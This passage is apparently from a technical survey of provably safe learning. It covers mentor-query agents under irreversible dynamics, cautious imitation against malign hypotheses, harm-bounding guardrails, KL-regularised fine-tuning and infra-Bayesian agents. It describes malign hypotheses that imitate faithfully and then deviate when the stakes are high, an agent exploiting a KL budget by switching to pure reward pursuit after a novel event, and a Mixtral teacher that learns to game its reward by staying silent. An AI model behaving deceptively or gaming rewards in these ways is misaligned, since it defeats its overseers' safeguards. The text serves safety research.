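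The number of sections must be between the number of queries and the number of steps. If there were as many sections as steps, each wrong action would reduce the chance of survival so little that an agent that was wrong every time would still have at least about a 61% chance of surviving.

### Which mentors an agent can learn from

The mentor in that construction can follow any pattern of actions. The positive theorem requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, where simplicity can be measured in either of two standard ways.

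The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every combination of two actions. For example, a class might consist of drivers who each brake whenever the car ahead is closer than some personal threshold. At any one distance, some of these drivers brake and others don't. But a driver who brakes at one distance also brakes at every shorter one, so the drivers can't produce all four combinations at any two distances, and the class has a VC dimension of 1.

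The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The adversary chooses each input after seeing everything so far, and all its answers must fit some policy in the class. For the drivers this number is infinite. The adversary picks a distance in the middle of the range where the threshold might still lie, waits for the learner's prediction, and declares the opposite correct. This halves the range but always leaves some threshold that fits, so the adversary can repeat it forever.

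The theorem holds for any sequence of inputs if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. It also holds with just a finite VC dimension if the inputs are *smoothed*, meaning that the adversary chooses a probability distribution for each input, rather than the input itself, and can't concentrate it too much. With a smoothness σ of 0.1, the probability that an input lands in a region is at most ten times the fraction of the space the region covers. After seven halvings, the range that still matters to the drivers' class covers under 1% of the space, so an input lands there with a probability of less than 8%.

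Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and query rate both go to zero. For inputs described by n numbers, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). They summarize the result as follows: if a policy class is learnable when there is no risk of catastrophe, it is still learnable when there is such a risk, provided the agent can ask for help.

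Local generalization is still necessary here because it limits the harm from each mistake, whereas a simple policy class limits only the number of mistakes. Without local generalization, suppose the mentor takes a special action in only one narrow section of the line, and any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. The class of such policies has a VC dimension of 2 and the inputs can be uniformly distributed, but an agent that rarely asks for help will almost certainly make a fatal mistake before it finds the section.

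With local generalization, an agent can do well even on a class that is unlearnable against an adversary in the ordinary sense. An adversary who keeps halving the range forces endless mistakes about the driver's threshold, but they occur ever closer to the threshold, where the wrong action does little harm. For inputs on a line, Plaut and colleagues analyse a separate algorithm that divides the line into intervals, makes one query in each, and splits an interval in two when too many inputs have landed in it. Their bound has explicit constants. With L = 1, inputs within one unit of each other and a million steps, one setting gives at most about 158,000 queries and a regret of at most 0.004. At 100 million steps, the same rule for choosing the setting gives at most 5 million queries, or 5% of the steps, and a regret of at most 0.0004. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether finite VC dimension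 is always enough against an unrestricted adversary.

### From ordinary learning to high reward

An agent could avoid every catastrophe by copying a mentor who does nothing. *Avoiding Catastrophe* therefore leaves open whether an agent can also earn high reward, with few queries, when some moves are irreversible and it gets only one attempt. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* proves that it can in Markov decision processes with infinitely many states. The proof chains three reductions, each turning a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

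The proof starts from a textbook learner that predicts the mentor's action at every step and gets feedback on every prediction. The first reduction gives this learner feedback on only about k randomly chosen steps out of T. If the original learner has regret R(k) over k steps, the new one has regret at most (T/k)·R(k) over all T. Because the policy class contains the mentor's policy, some learners have much lower regret than the textbook rate of about √k, which would be too weak for the rest of the proof. If the class has Littlestone dimension d, such a learner makes at most d mistakes however long it runs.

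The second reduction adds the request for help. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It computes the action that the learner from the first reduction proposes.
2. It searches its memory for situations in which it asked for help and the mentor took that same action, and measures the distance to the nearest one.
3. If the distance is greater than a threshold ε, it asks the mentor, follows the mentor's action and stores the situation in its memory.
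4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It still queries on the randomly chosen steps, to keep the learner improving.

If the proposed action is the one the mentor would take, it adds no regret. If it is wrong, it adds at most Lε by local generalization, because the mentor took the same action in a situation at most ε away. Total regret is therefore at most Lε times the number of mistakes.

Suppose situations lie on a line, with L = 1 and a Littlestone dimension of 5. Over 10,000 steps, the paper's settings are k = 1,000 and ε = 0.01. The learner makes at most 50 mistakes on average, each causing a loss of at most 0.01, so the average total loss is at most 0.5. Over 100 million steps, k is a million and ε is 0.0001. The limit on mistakes rises to 500, but the limit on total loss falls to 0.05, and random queries fall from 10% of the steps to 1%.

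Checking for familiarity would not be enough without the learner. An agent that was wrong at each of 10,000 steps, with a loss of 0.01 each time, could accumulate a total loss of 100 and would have no guarantee of surviving.

The third reduction extends this result to reward without changing the algorithm. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the bound on catastrophe holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs unrelated to catastrophe. For each step, they pick an arbitrary set of states and define the payoff as the probability that the next state falls in that set. This requires local generalization to hold for the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

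Let R be the bound on total regret from the second reduction. Since the sets were arbitrary, the agent and a mentor who started in the same place and worked alone have probabilities of being in any given set of states at any given step that differ by at most R. If R is 0.1, the agent is at most ten percentage points more likely than the mentor to be in a trap at that step. With rewards between 0 and 1, being in different states reduces the agent's expected reward by at most R per step, or TR over a run of T steps. Choosing different actions in the same state reduces it by at most another R over the whole run. The total reduction is at most (T + 1)R, a bound that is sublinear in T only if R goes to zero as T grows.

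This closeness also makes the mentor's job easier than in Kosoy's setting. If R is 0.1, then at any given step the agent has at most a 10% chance of being in a state the mentor would never have reached alone.

### How the bound grows with dimension

The full regret bound is

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T=O\Big(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\,\big(d\log T+1/\sigma\big)\Big),$$

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state and d is the VC dimension. When the class has a finite Littlestone dimension and the inputs are unrestricted, d is that dimension and the 1/σ term disappears. The number of queries grows with the same power of T.

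Dividing the total regret by T gives an average regret that falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)), multiplied by the other factors. If we ignore those factors, an average regret of 0.1 requires 10^(2n+2) steps. The last column of the table includes the bracketed factor for smoothed inputs, with L, d, σ and the unstated constant all set to 1.

| Dimensions n | Steps, other factors ignored | Steps with the factor ln T + 1 |
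|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁹ |
| 2 | 10⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | 10¹² | 8 × 10³⁴ |
| 10 | 10²² | 5 × 10⁷⁰ |

Even the smaller figure for ten dimensions is too large to reach in practice. An agent making a billion decisions a second would need over 300,000 years to make 10²² decisions, and it would query the mentor on about a tenth of them.

The reason is the agent's memory of familiar situations. The familiarity threshold is 0.01 in every row of the middle column. An agent needs about 100 examples to cover a line of length 1 at that spacing, but 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, to cover a ten-dimensional cube. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite state spaces in which every error is recoverable, so irreversibility is not the cause. To spare the agent from having to cover the whole space with queries, Plaut and colleagues suggest giving it recorded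 examples at the start.

Computation is another obstacle. Plaut and colleagues set out to avoid the computation that Bayesian updating requires, but the concrete algorithm in the second paper keeps a weight for every policy in a finite approximation of the mentor's class and lowers the weight of each policy that disagrees with the mentor's answer. The approximation can have as many as (41T)^d members, which is about 10⁵⁶ for 10,000 steps and a VC dimension of 10. Instead of a list of possible worlds, the agent may need a very long list of possible mentors, and the real mentor has to be in the class that the list approximates.

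### A guarantee relative to the mentor

The guarantee is limited by how well the mentor performs. If the mentor has a 50% chance of surviving the run, an agent with a regret of 0.1 is guaranteed a chance of roughly 45%. The agent cannot discover that the mentor is wrong, because it never uses rewards. Unlike Kosoy's theorem, Plaut's theorems allow a mentor who takes unsafe actions, but the agent may repeat those mistakes.

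The guarantee can be worthless if the mentor is bad enough. The 2024 text of the first paper defines regret as the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. If the mentor has a 1% chance of survival, an agent that is certain to fail has a regret of only 0.01. The logarithmic version fixes this, because the logarithm of a near-zero chance of survival is a large negative number, but an agent that matches this mentor would still almost certainly fail. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

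A poor mentor can also break the theorem's assumptions. When the mentor is optimal, local generalization follows from a milder condition, that the payoff of each action changes gradually as the situation changes. That condition is not enough if the mentor sometimes chooses badly. If a driver brakes for one cyclist but not for another in an almost identical position, copying the second response in the first case can be fatal, and no reasonable L satisfies the inequality.

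As in Kosoy's theorem, the mentor is assumed to respond only to the current situation. A surgeon who decides differently when tired violates this assumption unless the agent can observe the tiredness. The realizability assumption now covers only the mentor, not the environment, so it assumes less, but people may be no easier to describe than machines or operating theatres.

### Distance between situations for a language model

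Plaut and colleagues list language models as future work. If an agent built on a language model carries out tasks on a company's computers, its situation is presumably everything in its context: the instructions, the files it has read and the results of its earlier commands. The theorems apply only if the mentor's action in one situation would be nearly as good in any other situation a small distance away.

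Counting differences in the text would not reliably show whether a situation is new. Requests to delete the folders "build-old" and "build" differ by only a few characters, though one may be routine and the other disastrous. Two paraphrases of a harmless request may share hardly any words, and the agent would then ask for help needlessly.

A more promising choice is the distance between the vectors a neural network uses to represent the two contexts, which usually have thousands of dimensions. With n = 1,000, the bound would require 10²⁰⁰² steps for an average regret of 0.1. The situations that actually occur may fill only a small, lower-dimensional part of that space, which far fewer examples would cover, but even ten effective dimensions are too many for the bound to be useful. A network trained to predict text may also place two contexts close together because they are about the same subject,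 even if the right actions differ. The theorems need exact distances, and Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which is still an open problem.

Some differences between situations do not appear in the context. Suppose the same command, after the same conversation, runs against a test database on one day and against the live customer database on another. The distance between the two situations is zero, so local generalization requires the mentor's action in one to be exactly as good in the other. No choice of vectors can distinguish them, because the context does not record which database is in use. The theorems exclude such cases by assuming that the agent observes the full state.

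The main bounds also assume only two possible actions. The extension to more actions runs a separate copy of the learner for each one, so the bounds on regret and queries grow in proportion to the number of actions. For a model that picks each word fragment from a vocabulary of 50,000, the bounds grow by a factor of 50,000. Treating a whole command as one action would make each action more meaningful to a human mentor, but there are far more possible commands than word fragments. A designer could restrict the agent to a short menu of commands and have it ask for help before each unfamiliar use of one. This would bring the agent closer to the setting the theorem covers, but it would remove much of the flexibility that makes language models useful.

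## Cautious imitation when some hypotheses may be malign

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, present an agent that, unlike Plaut's, does not need a reliable measure of how far apart two situations are. It queries the mentor when its models of the mentor disagree, as Kosoy's agent does. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda are concerned about a model that has matched the mentor perfectly so far but will go wrong when it matters most.

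### Why a good record proves little

A *malign hypothesis* predicts well for a time and then makes predictions that lead the agent to do harm. Suppose a system learns to imitate an accountant who approves payments. One of its hypotheses is an accurate model of the accountant. Another makes identical predictions until there is a payment above ten million dollars, and then predicts that the accountant will send the money to a fraudster. As long as the two hypotheses agree, Bayes' rule keeps the ratio of their weights the same as in the prior, however many ordinary payments the system has seen.

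A hypothesis class can contain malign hypotheses even if nobody put them there deliberately. A class as broad as all computer programs includes programs that simulate agents with their own goals, and such an agent might predict accurately for now to gain influence later. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* credits this argument to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and applies it to a prior that covers all programs and favours short ones.

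Researchers disagree about how much weight these programs would get. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines and rejects six arguments, including Christiano's, that an advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* partly accepts his argument, with many reservations. It points out that the Solomonoff prior ignores that the predictor runs on a computer inside the world, an error an attacker might exploit.

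### One step of the imitator

The 2021 imitator is meant to be safe without anyone settling that dispute. It acts in an environment that never resets, and its hypotheses are policies the mentor might be following. These policies may involve chance and may depend on the entire history, so a mentor who remembers, tires or changes their mind causes no difficulty in principle. At each step the imitator does the following:

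1. It ranks the policies by their current weight. It keeps a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept policy gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. If the kept policies disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and it queries the mentor with the probability left over.
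4. After a query, it updates the weights on the mentor's choice. Its own actions leave the weights unchanged.

Suppose three policies have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The first policy always passes. The second has 0.3 out of a combined 0.9, or one third, so it also passes. The third has 0.1 out of 1, which is less than α, so it fails. Any α above 0.1 and up to one third would give the same result.

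| | Approve | Refuse | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Second policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the first policy is the true one, the mentor refuses 10% of the time. The imitator refuses on its own 10% of the time, and the mentor's refusals when queried add 4 percentage points, for a total of 14%. In general, if the imitator queries with probability q and the true policy is among those kept, no action is more than 1 + q times as likely as it would be under the mentor. Here q is 0.4, so the limit is 14%, which the imitator reaches exactly.

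Now suppose the first policy is malign, and when a large payment comes up, it gives probability 1 to sending the money to the fraudster. The second policy, which is the true one, gives probability 1 to refusing. The lowest probability for each action is zero, so the imitator is certain to query. The mentor refuses, and the malign policy's weight drops to zero. The imitator never has to identify the malign policy, because it can take an action without querying only if every kept policy gives that action some probability. This holds whether the malign policy had twice the weight of the true one or a hundred times, provided that α is low enough for the true one to stay in the kept set.

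A malign policy can still influence choices that the mentor might make either way. If the mentor would pick either of two actions with equal probability and a malign policy puts all its probability on the second, the imitator takes the second action half the time and queries the mentor the other half, so the second action happens 75% of the time. But each query has a 50% chance of eliminating the malign policy.

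### What the theorem guarantees

Let w be the prior weight of the mentor's true policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy has at most an α/w chance of ever dropping out of the kept set. So if the mentor would never take a certain action, the imitator has at most an α/w chance of ever taking it. With w at 0.01 and α at 0.0001, this bound is 1% over the imitator's whole lifetime.

Many disasters are merely unlikely under the mentor. Let p be the probability that some bad event happens within t steps if the mentor acts throughout, and let p′ be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true policy stays in the kept set. The proof shows that

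$$p'\,e^{-(t^2 s/p')^{1/3}}\le p,\qquad s=|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big),$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions. The left side rises with p′, so as p goes to zero, p′ must go to zero as well. Events that are unlikely enough under the mentor stay unlikely under the imitator.

The threshold for "unlikely enough" is extremely low, though. With two actions, 1,000 steps and the same w and α, guaranteeing that p′ is at most 1% requires p to be below about 10 to the power of minus 34 million. In practice, the theorem protects only against things the mentor would never do. One reason is that the factor of 1 + q applies at every step, so over 100 steps with a 10% chance of a query at each, it compounds to nearly 14,000. The factor also overstates the risk. When the imitator is certain to query, the mentor acts and nothing becomes more likely, but the formula still allows the probability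 to double.

The result also requires that the world respond the same way to an action whether the system or the mentor takes it, and that the mentor's choices not depend on which of them took earlier actions. The first condition could fail if a bank treats an instruction from software differently from one an accountant gives in person. The second could fail if an accountant acting as the mentor stops paying attention because the system rarely contacts them.

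The limit on queries also depends on s. If q_t is the query probability at step t, the expected sum of q_t³ over an infinite run is at most s. Because the sum is finite, the query probability must fall towards zero. In the example, s is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵, and a step with a query probability of 10% adds only 0.001 to the sum. The bound therefore allows nearly 5 × 10¹⁸ such steps, which would take about 150 years at a billion decisions per second.

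In a toy simulation, the imitator did far better than this. The mentor worked for a travel agency and relayed four yes-or-no preferences whenever one of three clients needed a restaurant. A client would quit if they found strong evidence that the recommendations no longer matched their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it made 487 queries on average and no client quit, whereas the theorem's value of s for this setup is above 10⁵⁰ if the policies start with equal weight. But every policy responded only to the latest request, so none could behave well for a while and then misbehave. The simulation is evidence that the bound is loose when no hypothesis is malign, but it did not test the imitator against malign hypotheses.

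### When the true policy is missing or too light

As with Kosoy's agent, the protection disappears if the true policy is not on the list. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption, realizability, infeasible in many contexts, because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They think it plausible that a close approximation would be enough, but they don't prove it. The assumption is easier to satisfy here than for a learner that models the whole world, because the imitator can be bigger than the human it models.

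A different problem is that the limit on queries grows quickly as the true policy's weight w shrinks. The designer has to set α well below w, because the bound α/w guarantees nothing if it is above 1. If α stays at a hundredth of w, then s grows as the fourth power of 1/w, so dividing w by ten multiplies the limit by ten thousand. Letting the mentor act alone at first would raise the true policy's weight, but only by taking weight from policies that disagree with the mentor during that period, and malign policies do not disagree until later.

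In the discussion under Cohen's forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano gave an example of why some dependence on w is unavoidable. Suppose a learner has 1,000 hypotheses, 999 of them malign, and faces 1,000 decisions. On one decision, all 999 malign hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action and only the true hypothesis disagrees. On each of the others, a single malign hypothesis disagrees with the rest, which predict the right action. Since one hypothesis disagrees with the other 999 on every decision, the learner cannot tell which decision is dangerous and has to query on all 1,000.

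Kosoy replied by sketching a rule that needs fewer queries, for a deterministic mentor who chooses between two actions. The rule assumes that the true hypothesis has a weight of at least δ and that all malign hypotheses together weigh at most ε. The learner takes an action if all the remaining hypotheses predict it, or if the hypotheses predicting it outweigh the others by more than ε, a margin too large for the malign ones to account for. Otherwise it queries the mentor. The number of queries is then roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε at 1% and δ at 0.01%, that is about 100 queries, compared with 10,000 under a limit proportional to 1/δ.

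Christiano accepted this for the simple case but thought that the ratio ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits to describe, a malign hypothesis could easily be 100 bits shorter than the true one. Cohen expected the true hypothesis to be shorter. A malign hypothesis has to compute what the mentor would do and also decide when to deviate, so the first part alone should be simpler than the whole. Christiano answered that a part can be more complex than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. Neither could prove their case, and how demanding the method is depends on who is right.

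Another commenter objected that the paper assumes the problem away by making the model a perfect Bayesian, but withdrew the objection. In the paper, Bayesian updating represents the training process, and the models it selects may pursue goals of their own. The imitator must consult many models at once, which is difficult in practice. Christiano suspected that efficient algorithms would mostly run only one model.

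### Bounding the chance of harm

The same selection rule can also be used to check an agent that isn't an imitator. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, put a guardrail between an agent and the world. Here the hypotheses are theories of the world, and each assigns a probability that a proposed action causes harm. The guardrail keeps theories by the rule above and blocks the action if the highest probability among them exceeds a threshold.

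Suppose the weights are again 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the theories put the chance of harm at 1%, 20% and 90%. The weighted average is about 16%. The guardrail instead uses the highest estimate among the theories it keeps. With α at 0.2 it keeps the first two and uses 20%, and with α at 0.05 it keeps all three and uses 90%. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true risk, at any time or for any proposed action. A simpler rule picks the theory with the largest product of weight and estimated harm. It eventually gives a safe bound when the observations are independent draws from one distribution, but an agent that keeps changing its own circumstances doesn't produce such data.

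Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a ten-armed bandit whose payouts depended on a hidden ten-bit string, which gave 1,024 theories. If a payout exceeded a set level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average. A 95% guarantee would require α below 0.00005, which is presumably well within the range where the guardrail rejects almost every action.

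The rule also helps with a pair of theories like the two models of the accountant. In one theory, the variable "harm" means that harm has occurred, and in the other it means that someone has recorded harm. The two agree as long as the records are accurate, so the data cannot distinguish them. If α is low enough, the guardrail very probably keeps both, and it can then block the first attempt to tamper with the records if the first theory counts tampering as harm.

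### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

Developers commonly fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning while penalizing it for departing from a *base policy*, a model trained to predict human text. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence an observer would gain, on average, that the tuned model is acting rather than the base policy. If the limit on KL divergence is 10 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), the tuned model can reliably do something that the base policy would do once in 22,000 tries.

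*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that limiting a capable agent's KL divergence from a base policy may hardly restrain it if the base policy is an ordinary Bayesian imitator. For every program that models the human, there is another that behaves identically until some new event happens and then maximizes the agent's reward. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight, and no data can lower that ratio until the event happens. The imitator on its own would rarely act on a hypothesis with so little weight, but the agent can exploit it by waiting for the event and then switching to pursuing reward. The switch adds only about 14 nats to the KL divergence, once, even if the humans in the training data would never have acted that way.

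More data helps only by making the simplest new event more complicated to describe, and this happens more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. The theorem concerns an idealized imitator that no computer can run, so the same paper's experiment with a real language model matters. Mixtral served as both the student and the teacher's base policy, and reinforcement learning rewarded the teacher when the student's replies sounded positive. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of the budget in the first few turns, after which staying silent used almost none. GPT-3.5 judged the untuned teacher better in 89% of comparisons.

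The agent was often silent with the budget of 10 nats too. It seems unlikely that even one conversation in 22,000 in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from real human behaviour than from the model of it. The theoretical argument also requires that the best strategy for a reward is always simple, which the experiment did not show.

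Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator from 2021 as the base policy. As long as the true policy is in the set the imitator keeps, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would. The agent's distance from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its distance from the human, and any action the human would never take carries an infinite penalty. Sometimes no action fits within the budget, and the agent must ask for help. Nobody knew how to approximate the cautious imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to trust a handful of separately trained models when a catastrophe was possible.

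### Later versions for trained models

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) does use a handful of models. The method picks one of k models at random, draws an output from it, and accepts that output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. If it accepts nothing after a set number of tries, it abstains. With the two policies in the table, s = 1 and a single try, it approves with probability 0.5, refuses with 0.1 and abstains with 0.4, the same probabilities as the 2021 imitator. The designer must assume that enough of the models are safe, much as Cohen must assume that the true policy is on the list. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) shows that an adversary who controls the unsafe models can sharply weaken the method, and proposes excluding models that look unsafe on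 a given task.

Another line of work tries to train a single predictor that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) called this design Scientist AI, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for its safety. The training data records most text as a claim that somebody made, so it treats "a company wrote that this drug is safe" as a fact and "this drug is safe" as a hypothesis. Training rewards the predictor only for matching the Bayesian posterior on a fixed dataset, never for what happens after people act on its predictions. A guardrail withholds answers that, by the predictor's own estimate, would cause too much harm.

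The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others. The other is the largest factor by which training could raise that share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that both numbers are small because a dangerous predictor would have to understate harm consistently across many questions, which few predictors would do by chance, and because training contains no signal that favours those few. The multiplication is sound, but the safety case depends on these two arguments, and they acknowledge that the formal condition on training is hard to test from a system's behaviour. The theorem does not cover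 harms that a single mistaken answer could cause.

If malign hypotheses had substantial weight in the posterior, even a perfectly trained predictor would reproduce their predictions. The argument rules this out with the assumptions that the prior and the dataset are neutral and that the posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail.

### Can a cautious imitator exceed its mentor?

One objection is that an imitator is no more capable than the person it imitates, so the 2021 imitator cannot design a vaccine if its mentor cannot. One proposal is to run many imitators together, each passing parts of a problem to others. Christiano noted that with N copies, the error in each might have to be as small as 1/N.

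An agent that optimizes within a limit on its KL divergence from the cautious imitator can outperform imitation alone. Suppose a human would think of an excellent solution once in 1,000 attempts. Choosing it every time uses at least 6.9 nats per choice, so a limit of 20 nats allows at most two such choices. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman" performance and say they have no route to the highest levels. Scientist AI avoids this limit by estimating what is true rather than what a person would say. But acting on those estimates requires building an agent around the predictor, and the 2026 theorem doesn't cover that agent.

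Ebtekar and Cohen's agent can outperform its best mentor at familiar kinds of work, but the penalty that keeps it from causing new catastrophes also keeps it from equally simple achievements that no mentor can accomplish.

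## Infra-Bayesian agents and their regret bounds

Each agent described so far needs an exact description of its environment or its mentor among its hypotheses, and no learner is likely to have one for the world at large. "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity," Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021). Kosoy and Alexander Appel, a colleague who writes online as Diffractor, developed *infra-Bayesianism*, in which a hypothesis can specify one true fact about the world and leave the rest open.

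### Betting on half of the bits

Suppose an agent watches a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0. The odd-numbered bits come from a process the agent cannot compute. Before each bit, the agent bets on 0, bets on 1 or passes. A correct bet earns one unit, a wrong bet loses one, and passing earns nothing. An agent that knows only the rule for the even bits can bet on 0 at even steps and pass at odd ones. Over 1,000 steps it earns 500 units, whatever the odd bits are.

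A Bayesian learner that knows the same rule can do worse. Suppose all its hypotheses treat the odd bits as flips of a coin with a fixed, unknown bias. At odd steps it bets on whichever value has come up more often so far, or on 0 if they are tied. If the odd bits alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, it loses all of those bets and finishes with nothing.

The rule "every even bit is 0" corresponds to a set of probability distributions over sequences, namely all those that give the rule a probability of 1. This is a *credal set*, a closed convex set of distributions. *Closed* means that the set includes its limit points, and *convex* means that it includes every mixture of its members. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set with one member. The *lower expectation* of a quantity f under a credal set K is the smallest expected value that any member gives,

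$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_K[f]=\min_{\mu\in K}\mathbb{E}_\mu[f].$$

An infra-Bayesian agent chooses the *maximin* policy, the one whose reward has the highest lower expectation. In the betting game, any bet at an odd step has a lower expectation of −1, because some member of the set makes the bet certain to lose. Passing gives 0, so the agent passes.

The same rule protects an agent from an opponent who can predict it. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example with two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of either answer. A predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask. A correct bet on the answer pays $1.10 and a wrong one costs $1. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that Omega's choice has nothing to do with the answers, so he expects to gain five cents per bet. But Omega knows the answers and how Bob will bet, and asks a question Bob will get wrong whenever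 there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, makes no assumption about how Omega chooses. Every way of betting then has a negative lower expectation, so she declines to bet.

An agent usually starts with many credal sets and a prior over them. It takes the lower expectation within each set and averages the results using the prior weights.

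### Why an update needs an offset

An agent that plans for the worst case can have problems when it learns something. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel and Kosoy's first full account of the theory, illustrates this with a game in which the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent is in one of two environments, but it doesn't know which and has no probabilities for them. In COPY, it gets a reward of 1 if it says what the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

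| Plan made before the toss | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of the coin | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to always say "tails". Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of one half, so neither becomes less plausible. "Heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both words now have a lower expectation of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

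The agent has forgotten what its plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails, which was 1 in COPY but only 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. An *affine measure* keeps this information. It consists of a probability distribution μ, a weight λ and an offset b, and it values a reward f at λ𝔼_μ[f] + b. A member of an ordinary credal set has a weight of 1 and an offset of 0. When the agent observes an event E, it updates each affine measure as follows, where U is the reward that its plan would earn:

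$$\lambda\to\lambda\,\mu(E),\qquad \mu\to\mu(\,\cdot\mid E),\qquad b\to b+\lambda\,\mu(\text{not }E)\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[U\mid \text{not }E].$$

The weight records how strongly each distribution predicted the observation. The offset records the expected reward from what might have happened but did not.

After heads, both environments have a weight of 0.5. COPY has an offset of 0.5 × 1, or 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS has an offset of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The agent can then value each word:

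- "Tails" is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.5.
- "Heads" is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.25.

The agent says "tails", as planned, and the two guarantees match those in the table. A final rescaling brings the total back to 1 without changing which word is better.

The offsets depend on the plan, even if the plan is bad. Suppose the agent had committed to saying "heads" after tails. The offsets would then be 0 and 0.25, "heads" would guarantee 0.25, and "tails" would guarantee 0. The agent should now say "heads", which is also the best choice in the table given that commitment.

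These plans contain no randomness. An agent that could secretly randomize after heads, saying "tails" three times out of four, would guarantee 0.625. Diffractor and Vanessa leave out secret randomization because a real agent's random number generator is part of its environment and may be biased or visible to others. To compute the offset in the update, the agent also has to know what it would have done in situations that never arose and what it would have earned there.

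### Regret against a guaranteed value

Ordinary regret compares the agent with the best policy for the actual environment. No such comparison is possible for a hypothesis that does not specify an environment, so infra-Bayesian regret uses the best value that the hypothesis guarantees. Suppose hypothesis H assigns a credal set H(x) of outcomes to each action x. Over N rounds, the regret of policy π is

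$$\mathrm{Regret}_N(\pi,H)=N\max_x\min_{\zeta\in H(x)}\mathbb{E}_\zeta[r]\;-\;\min_{\nu}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N}r_n\Big],$$

where ν ranges over every way the world could behave without violating H. The world may change over time and may react to what the agent has done. If every H(x) has one member, this is ordinary regret.

In the betting game with alternating odd bits, an agent that passes at every odd step has zero regret relative to the rule for the even bits. The agent earns 500 units, while someone who knew the whole sequence would have earned 1,000, so its ordinary regret is 500.

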